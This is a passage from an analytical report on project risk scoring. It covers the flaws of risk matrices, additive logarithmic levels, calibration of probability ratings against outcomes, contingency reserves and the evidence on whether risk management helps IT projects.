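Participants also preferred reducing a risk's impact to reducing its likelihood, by about 55% to 45%. Either option lowered the risk by one level, a factor of about five, so expected loss gives no reason to prefer either.

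Colours can affect decisions too. *Which risk should I fix?*, a leaflet from the Winton Centre, the Cambridge research group behind these experiments, reports that people favour measures that move a risk into a different colour. This bias was strongest among people who were good with numbers.

On the A and B scales, this could lead a team to choose a much less effective measure. Suppose that scores of 12 or more are red, and that the team can take only one of two measures. The first cuts the chance of a 15-week delay from 41% to 39%, which lowers the score from 12 to 8, so the risk is no longer red. The second cuts the chance of another 15-week delay from 59% to 41%, which leaves the score at 12. A team that wants fewer red entries will choose the first, although it saves only 0.3 weeks on average and the second saves 2.7.

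### Adding levels instead of multiplying them

The best technical defence of ordinal ratings is that a company can design levels whose numbers mean something. Suppose that each probability level and each impact level covers values r times as large as the level below. The level numbers are then rounded logarithms, and adding logarithms is equivalent to multiplying the original quantities. For a risk with probability level p and impact level i:

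k × r^(p + i) ≤ expected loss ≤ k × r^(p + i + 2)

Here k is a constant that depends on where the two scales start. If one risk's sum is at least two higher than another's, its expected loss can't be smaller. If the sums differ by one, the order may be wrong, but the lower-ranked risk's expected loss is at most r times the other's. If the sums are equal, the expected losses can differ by a factor of up to r².

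When each level is double the one below it, r is 2. The impact scale for A and B already works this way, and the matching probability levels are about 3–6%, 6–12.5%, 12.5–25%, 25–50% and 50–100%. A now has levels 4 and 4, which add up to 8, and B has levels 4 and 3, which add up to 7, so A correctly ranks above B.

Multiplying these levels would still cause reversals. A 5% chance of a 30-week delay has level 1 for probability and level 5 for delay, while an 8% chance of a five-week delay has levels 2 and 3. The first risk has the larger expected loss, at 1.5 weeks against 0.4. Adding the levels gives 6 and 5, which ranks the risks correctly, but multiplying them gives 5 and 6, which reverses the order.

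Under a safety standard that Krisper discusses, car makers already add the levels for a hazard's severity, how often drivers are exposed to it and how easily they can control it. Krisper calls this an arbitrary convention, because arithmetic has no meaning on an ordinal scale. That objection fails if the levels rise by a constant ratio, since they are then more than ordinal. Krisper's complaint about vague boundaries is stronger. The standard's guidance describes one exposure level as "a few times a year" and the next as "once a month or more often", so it is unclear where something that happens every six weeks belongs.

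Wider logarithmic levels cover a greater range but give less detail. Five doubling levels can't distinguish a 2% risk from a 0.1% risk, because both fall below the scale or in an open-ended bottom level. The UK register's fivefold levels can separate them, but if its impact levels also rose fivefold, two risks with the same sum could differ by a factor of 25. The guarantee also fails wherever the lowest or highest level is open-ended.

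### Triage, discussion and poor data

Supporters of matrices mostly defend them on practical grounds. Julian Talbot (2018), a risk consultant, accepts that they have many limitations but finds them very effective for getting timely results in a workshop. Talbot also argues that critics often choose examples with badly designed matrices or vaguely described risks, which would make any method fail.

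That argument is fair for some of the examples and for the survey of oil and gas papers, but not for Cox's proofs, which also apply to the best possible designs. The proofs still allow a team to use a matrix for quick triage, separating the most serious risks from the least serious. A matrix that meets the first condition never rates a smaller risk red and a larger one green, whatever the correlation between probability and impact. But the team can't treat yellow as reliably worse than green, or rank risks within a colour. Cox advised using matrices "with caution" rather than abandoning them.

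The proofs don't cover the benefits of discussion. *A Structured Framework for Prioritizing Unsafe Control Actions in STPA* (2025), a paper on aviation safety, cites the robust discussions that matrices promote, and adapts the matrix instead of replacing it. A team may well learn something by arguing about whether to rate a supplier's failure 2 or 3, but it can do that without multiplying the ratings afterwards. Krisper also repeats Hubbard's warning that talking about risks can make people feel they have achieved something whether or not their decisions improve.

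If most project data are too poor for anything finer than five levels, coarse ratings may be justified, but multiplying the level numbers is not. A team that knows only that A's probability is between 20% and 40% and its delay between 8 and 16 weeks can multiply the midpoints, 30% and 12 weeks, to get an expected delay of 3.6 weeks. The midpoints for B, 50% and 6 weeks, give 3.0 weeks. This requires no information beyond the definitions of the levels. For risks spread evenly within those levels, it gives the right order about 68% of the time, compared with 32% for the scores of 8 and 9.

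## What do the calibration findings imply for the design of risk scoring schemes?

A team that records percentages and does the arithmetic correctly can still set aside far too little time if its probabilities are too low. Suppose a hypothetical project has 20 independent risks, each of which would delay it by four weeks, and the team rates each risk at 20%. The expected delay is 20 × 0.2 × 4 = 16 weeks, so the manager adds a 16-week reserve to the schedule, which covers up to four of the risks. If the ratings are right, four or fewer risks occur about 63% of the time.

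If such risks actually occur 35% of the time, the expected loss is 28 weeks, and the reserve is enough only 12% of the time.

A reserve needs an allowance for chance variation as well as a correction for this bias. The National Research Council's *The Owner's Role in Project Risk Management* (2005) illustrates the difference with an order for valves. If counts taken from drawings are 17% too low on average, the buyer adds 17%, then a further allowance because the shortfall varies by chance. In the hypothetical project, correcting the bias raises the reserve from 16 weeks to 28, which is enough 60% of the time. A manager who wants to be at least 90% sure that the reserve will be enough needs 40 weeks.

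### Risks with a shared cause

These figures assume the risks are independent. Munshi, in *Cost and Schedule Risk Analysis*, criticises project cost simulations for making the same assumption when most things in a project are closely connected.

Suppose one project in four has an inexperienced team. Each risk has a 50% chance of occurring on those projects and a 10% chance on the others, so the average is still 20%. The table also shows a shared cause with chances of 65% and 25%, which gives an average of 35% across all projects.

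| Average frequency | Shared cause | Expected loss (weeks) | Chance that 16 weeks is enough | Chance of losing more than 40 weeks | Reserve needed to be 90% sure (weeks) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | No | 16 | 63% | under 0.1% | 24 |
| 20% | Yes | 16 | 72% | 10% | 44 |
| 35% | No | 28 | 12% | 5% | 40 |
| 35% | Yes | 28 | 31% | 22% | 56 |

The shared cause makes the 16-week reserve sufficient more often, because most projects then have few problems. But it also makes very long delays much more common. Perfectly calibrated ratings don't prevent this, since 20% is right on average for every risk. The team needs to record the shared cause as well as the ratings. A team that knows it is inexperienced should rate each risk at 50%.

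### Two faults that need different repairs

A company can correct ratings that are consistently too low if the risks it rates higher still occur more often. The table shows two hypothetical companies, each with 60 closed risks at every one of three rating levels. A risk is closed once it has occurred or can no longer occur.

| Level and stated probability | Company X: risks that occurred | Company Y: risks that occurred |
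|---|---|---|
| Low (10%) | 12 of 60 (20%) | 20 of 60 (33%) |
| Medium (30%) | 24 of 60 (40%) | 22 of 60 (37%) |
| High (50%) | 39 of 60 (65%) | 21 of 60 (35%) |

Company X should replace its stated probabilities with 20%, 40% and 65%. Its managers can keep choosing "low", "medium" or "high", while the company uses the new figures to set reserves and compare risks.

Company Y gains almost nothing from relabelling. Giving more weight to "high" ratings doesn't help either, since the ratings contain no useful information about probability. The company should treat every risk as having a 35% chance of occurring and rank risks by the size of the loss. To improve on that, it needs better predictors. In the Norwegian maintenance study, for example, whether a maintainer had helped to develop the program predicted problems better than the maintainer's confidence did.

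Coleman, Summerville and Dameron (2006), in *Making Risk Management Tools More Credible*, describe a correction for companies that know how far their projects overran but not which risks occurred. It changes the impact scale instead of the probabilities. In their example, the cost of building a ship typically grows by 4%, and its risk register lists about 100 risks with an average probability of 0.5. The average impact must therefore be 4% / (100 × 0.5) = 0.08% of the estimate, or $800,000 for a $1 billion ship. They put this value in the middle of the impact scale.

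The total then matches past experience, but the individual risks may be wrong. In the 20-risk project, raising each impact from four weeks to seven would give the correct expected loss of 28 weeks without changing the 20% ratings. It would also put the chance of losing more than 40 weeks at 20%, when the true figure is 5%. In *Annie Oakleying the Risk Cube*, Braxton, Brown and colleagues (2025) similarly object to doubling every risk to match past overruns, because this distorts the range of possible costs and attributes the shortfall to the wrong causes.

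Coleman and colleagues preferred estimates based on past projects. They thought risk registers almost always understate risk, partly because the small risks that nobody lists often add up to more than the largest listed risk.

### How many closed risks are enough

The usual 95% margin of error for an observed frequency p, based on n independent risks, is roughly:

1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n)

If 35% of the risks at some level occurred, the margin is 30 percentage points with 10 closed risks, 13 with 50, and 9 with 100. For the difference between two levels with n closed risks each, the margin is:

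1.96 × √((p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)) / n)

At Company X, neighbouring levels differ by at least 20 points and the margin is at most 17, so the levels appear to discriminate. At Company Y, "high" risks occurred 2 points more often than "low" ones, with a margin of 17. Its levels might discriminate a little, but much less well than Company X's.

A company planning such a test should collect enough risks to make the margin of error smaller than the gap it expects. If the two were equal, the test would miss a real gap of that size about half the time.

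| True frequencies at the two levels | Closed risks per level for the margin to equal the gap | Closed risks per level for an 80% chance of detecting the gap |
|---|---|---|
| 20% and 50% | 18 | 36 |
| 20% and 40% | 39 | 79 |
| 20% and 30% | 143 | 291 |
| 30% and 38% | 268 | 547 |

The last row matches the difference between the maintainers' confident and unsure answers. A company would need more than a thousand closed risks to reliably detect a difference that small.

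A company that completes ten projects a year, each with 20 risks, closes 200 risks a year. If these are spread evenly over five levels, each level has 40, enough to detect large gaps but not small ones. With three levels, each has about 67. Risks that share a cause provide less information than independent ones. If one project in four has an inexperienced team, as in the example above, 200 risks from ten projects measure the overall frequency only about as precisely as 44 independent risks.

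Until it has enough data, a company can combine each level's record with the overall base rate. Kendrick recommends Bayesian methods, which adjust a prior expectation as results come in. A simple version treats the base rate as if it came from ten earlier risks:

Adjusted probability = (risks that occurred + 10 × base rate) / (closed risks + 10)

If four of five "high" risks occurred and the base rate is 35%, counting the base rate as ten additional risks gives an adjusted probability of (4 + 3.5) / (5 + 10) = 50%, compared with the raw rate of 80%. Designers can choose a number other than ten. A larger number makes the estimate more stable but slower to respond to new results.

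### A register entry that someone can check

The following hypothetical entry contains what a company needs to score a risk later.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Event and date | The supplier delivers the tested payment module after 1 March |
| Base rate | 7 of the last 20 supplier deliveries were late (35%) |
| Ratings made separately | 20%, 30% and 70%; average 40% |
| Loss if it occurs | 4 weeks |
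| Planned response | Hire a second supplier by 15 January |
| Probability with the response | 15% |
| Outcome | Second supplier hired; module on time |

Braxton and colleagues recommend assessing probability and impact as quantities before sorting them into levels. They also propose a scale on which scores of 1, 2, 3 and 4 are centred on 20%, 40%, 60% and 80%, so that a score of 4 means twice the probability of a score of 2. With a similar impact scale, multiplying the two scores gives a result roughly proportional to expected loss, which avoids some of the faults of ordinary risk scores.

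The drawback is that the five-point version has no coloured cells for probabilities below 10%. In their example, each impact point is worth $2 million, so a typical risk in the lowest coloured cell has an expected loss of 20% × $2 million = $400,000. A 9% chance of losing $10 million has an expected loss of $900,000 but falls outside the coloured cells. Finer scales reduce this problem, and a team that has recorded percentages can avoid it by ranking risks by expected loss.

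A risk scoring scheme should define the event and the date for each risk. *Assessing risk probability* warns that guidelines confuse people by using "frequency", "likelihood" and "chance" as if they all meant probability. The US Department of Homeland Security has its programmes write each risk as an "if/then" statement of the event and its consequence. Adding a deadline makes it clear when to record the outcome. The student projects in Tampere show why precise wording matters, since the researchers had to decide whether a listed risk of someone leaving covered an actual departure.

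**Raters should see the base rate before they give a rating.** The support for this rule is indirect. In Jørgensen and Sjøberg's experiment, ranges based on past errors contained the actual effort more often than ranges set by judgement. Kendrick advises managers to check old project reports and also to ask colleagues "off the record", because the reports may not match what happened. Staying close to the base rate improves people's scores when they can't reliably tell risks apart, but the base rate can also become an anchor and lead them to overlook real differences between risks.

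**Risk scoring schemes should collect ratings before any discussion.** In the example, the Brier score of the 40% average is 0.047 better than the average of the three people's individual scores, whether or not the module is late. This difference equals the variance of their ratings, so it disappears if everyone copies the first figure they hear.

An internal prediction market is another way to combine opinions. Employees trade a contract that pays, say, $10 if a module is late. If it trades at $3.50, the price implies a probability of about 35%. Trading rewards people for revealing doubts that they might not raise in a meeting, but a few traders can move the price in a small market, and someone who has bet on a delay would profit from causing one. A company should therefore score market prices against outcomes in the same way as managers' ratings.

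A risk scoring scheme should record outcomes and score them regularly. Braxton and colleagues, who work with large US government programmes, write that these have years of monthly risk data but have generally not done a good "postmortem" on them. They expect impact ratings to be easier to check than probabilities, because the cost or delay from a single problem is measurable.

Once or twice a year, the company can compare the Brier score of its ratings with the score it would get by always stating the base rate, and count how many of the risks rated at each level occurred. For forecasts of effort or cost, Jørgensen suggests noting the probability that each forecast gave to the actual result or anything lower. If a forecast gave an 80% chance of needing 1,000 hours or less and the project took 1,000 hours, the value is 0.8. Over many projects, these values should be spread evenly between 0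 and 1. Too many values near both 0 and 1 mean the forecast ranges are too narrow, and too many in the middle mean they are too wide.

Krisper cites Hubbard's proposal to use regular, immediate feedback to evaluate the assessment method itself, since feedback can show that a model is unrealistic or omits something important. This may be more useful than relying on feedback to improve the raters. The developers in Gruschke and Jørgensen's experiment seldom became more realistic, and a company can correct managers' ratings even if they keep judging risks the same way.

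### Scoring a risk after a response

The example entry gives two probabilities that the module will be late, 40% without a second supplier and 15% with one. The company should score the probability that matches what it did. It hired the second supplier and the module was on time, so the score is (0.15 − 0)² = 0.0225. Scoring the 40% would give 0.16 and penalise the team for a delay it may have prevented.

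Risk responses often begin partway through a project. A scoring scheme can account for this by asking every quarter for the probability that the event will occur in the next three months, given the responses already in place. A constant risk of 40% a year is about 12% a quarter. If the company hires a second supplier in April, the first quarter's rating stays unchanged and the next one reflects the hire.

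Neither method shows whether the response was worthwhile. The team expected the second supplier to save (0.40 − 0.15) × 4 weeks, or one week on average, but nobody knows what would have happened without it. A company could test cheap precautions against minor risks by choosing at random which risks to treat. It would need about 50 risks in each group for a good chance of detecting a fall from 40% to 15% in the share of risks that occur.

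### Reserves compared with actual overruns

Most of the evidence on whether reserves match overruns comes from construction. Baccarini's *The Maturing Concept of Estimating Project Cost Contingency* reports that companies most often add a flat percentage based on intuition and experience. It cites research by Merrow and Schroeder that found no visible relationship between the size of the reserve and how much costs grew.

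Hollmann's *Improve Your Contingency Estimates for More Realistic Project Budgets* reports that large chemical plant projects overran their budgets, including the reserve, by a median of 21%. Companies typically allowed 5–10% for risk when they needed about 31%. Small projects run by individual plants tended to finish slightly under budget, because their managers padded the estimates to avoid arguments over extra money. A single correction for the whole company would therefore make one group's budgets worse.

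Simulation doesn't necessarily help. In one common method, the team gives a low and a high figure for each item in the estimate, and a computer draws random values thousands of times to calculate a range for the total. Hollmann cites research showing that this method produces a reserve of about 9% of the estimate, with a standard deviation of 4 percentage points, whatever the project's actual risks.

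Munshi describes a similar problem. Costs grew more on projects that were poorly defined when the company approved them, but those projects had no larger reserves than others, with or without simulation. Munshi's employer, the consultancy IPA, sells an alternative method, and Hollmann is also a consultant in this field.

The results were much better in Napier and Liu (2008), in *The predictive validity and performance drivers of risk-based estimating*. They studied 11 water projects around Sydney, for which a single estimating team had held workshops with the people involved. Participants agreed on ranges for costs and on probabilities and impacts for the risks that remained after planned precautions, and a simulation combined them. An 80% range is available for ten of the projects, and it contained the adjusted final cost in nine. Seven of the 11 projects finished within their budget or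 target, and the largest overrun was 4%. (The paper's conclusion mentions only two overruns, both below 1%, but its tables show four.)

However, Napier and Liu left out projects with many large scope changes, and subtracted costs caused by risks that the model didn't include. Those are the problems most likely to push a project outside its range. The study suggests that a well-run workshop can produce realistic figures for the risks it lists, but not that the list will be complete.

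Regression models predict cost growth from the features of past projects. The results that Baccarini reviews vary widely:

- For 44 plants using new processes, a model based on factors such as unproven technology and how well the project was defined explained 83% of the variation in cost growth.
- For 620 Norwegian road projects, estimated cost and completion time explained only 21% of the variation in a stepwise model.
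- For US highway projects, models based on the lowest bid came within 10% of the final cost for 69–77% of projects that the researchers had not used to build them. But a company has that figure only once contractors have bid.

Baccarini also lists a study by Burroughs and Juntima (2004), which used project definition, new technology, complexity, contracting strategy and the share of equipment to predict the reserve for industrial facilities. *Estimation of Cost Contingency for Air Force Construction Projects* compares a model with existing practice using data from 203 projects, and reports that the model captured 44% of actual cost overruns, against 20% for existing practice.

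Hollmann recommends using both history and judgement. A regression model sets an allowance for general weaknesses, such as a vague specification, and the team adds the expected loss from the few most serious risks specific to the project. If the model gives 10% on a $1 million estimate and the specific risks add $50,000, the reserve is $150,000. A software company could use its own past overruns instead of the regression, but it should not then add risks that typically contributed to those overruns, because it would count them twice.

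Expected loss is also a poor basis for setting the reserve for a single large risk. Braxton and colleagues give the example of a $100 million project with a 50% chance of costing an extra $20 million. The expected loss is $10 million, but a reserve of that size is always wrong because the project will need either $20 million or nothing. Hollmann suggests that senior managers decide whether to hold the full sum for such a risk and release it only if the risk occurs.

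The US Department of Energy already corrects its early estimates by adding growth factors based on past projects. It does so because its projects often cost more than the top of their early ranges. Braxton and colleagues report that these overruns occur even though the department's process combines a detailed risk register with a simulation that allows for correlations.

### Does risk management improve IT projects?

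Better ratings are useful only if they lead to better decisions, and the evidence that formal risk management makes IT projects more successful is thin. *Does risk management contribute to IT project success?* (De Bakker, Boonstra and Wortmann, 2010) is a meta-analysis of the evidence for and against. De Bakker's conference paper *Risk management does (not) contribute to project success*, which draws on the same team's research, calls the existing knowledge "anecdotal" and based largely on how risk management is supposed to work. Some studies found benefits such as more punctual delivery. Others found that teams skipped steps and managers denied or ignored risks, so a lack of benefit may mean that people did not follow the process properly.

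The conference paper also describes a year-long project to install business software at a food company. The project manager held sessions to identify risks and rated them high, medium or low. All four interviewees considered the project a success, and all except the users' representative thought that assigning each risk to a particular person had strongly influenced the result. But users also said that some functions had become worse and that staff had to send faxes again. A single project cannot show what would have happened without risk management.

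*The communicative effect of risk identification on project success* (De Bakker, Boonstra and Wortmann, 2014) reports a stronger test, an experiment with 53 project groups. It studied only risk identification and linked that activity's effect on success to communication. If the benefit comes from talking about risks, a team may gain it even when its probabilities are badly calibrated. Jørgensen's experiments, in which longer risk lists tended to make people more optimistic, suggest that the team's estimates may not improve as well.

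In interviews reported in de Bakker and Boonstra's *Risk management affecting IS/IT project success through communicative action*, people involved in projects described deliberately using risk management to send messages and influence others' behaviour. A manager may rate a risk "high" to get a director's attention, which can help the project but spoils the rating as a forecast. A company can reduce this conflict by recording the probability of the event, which it later scores, separately from whether the manager wants help with it.
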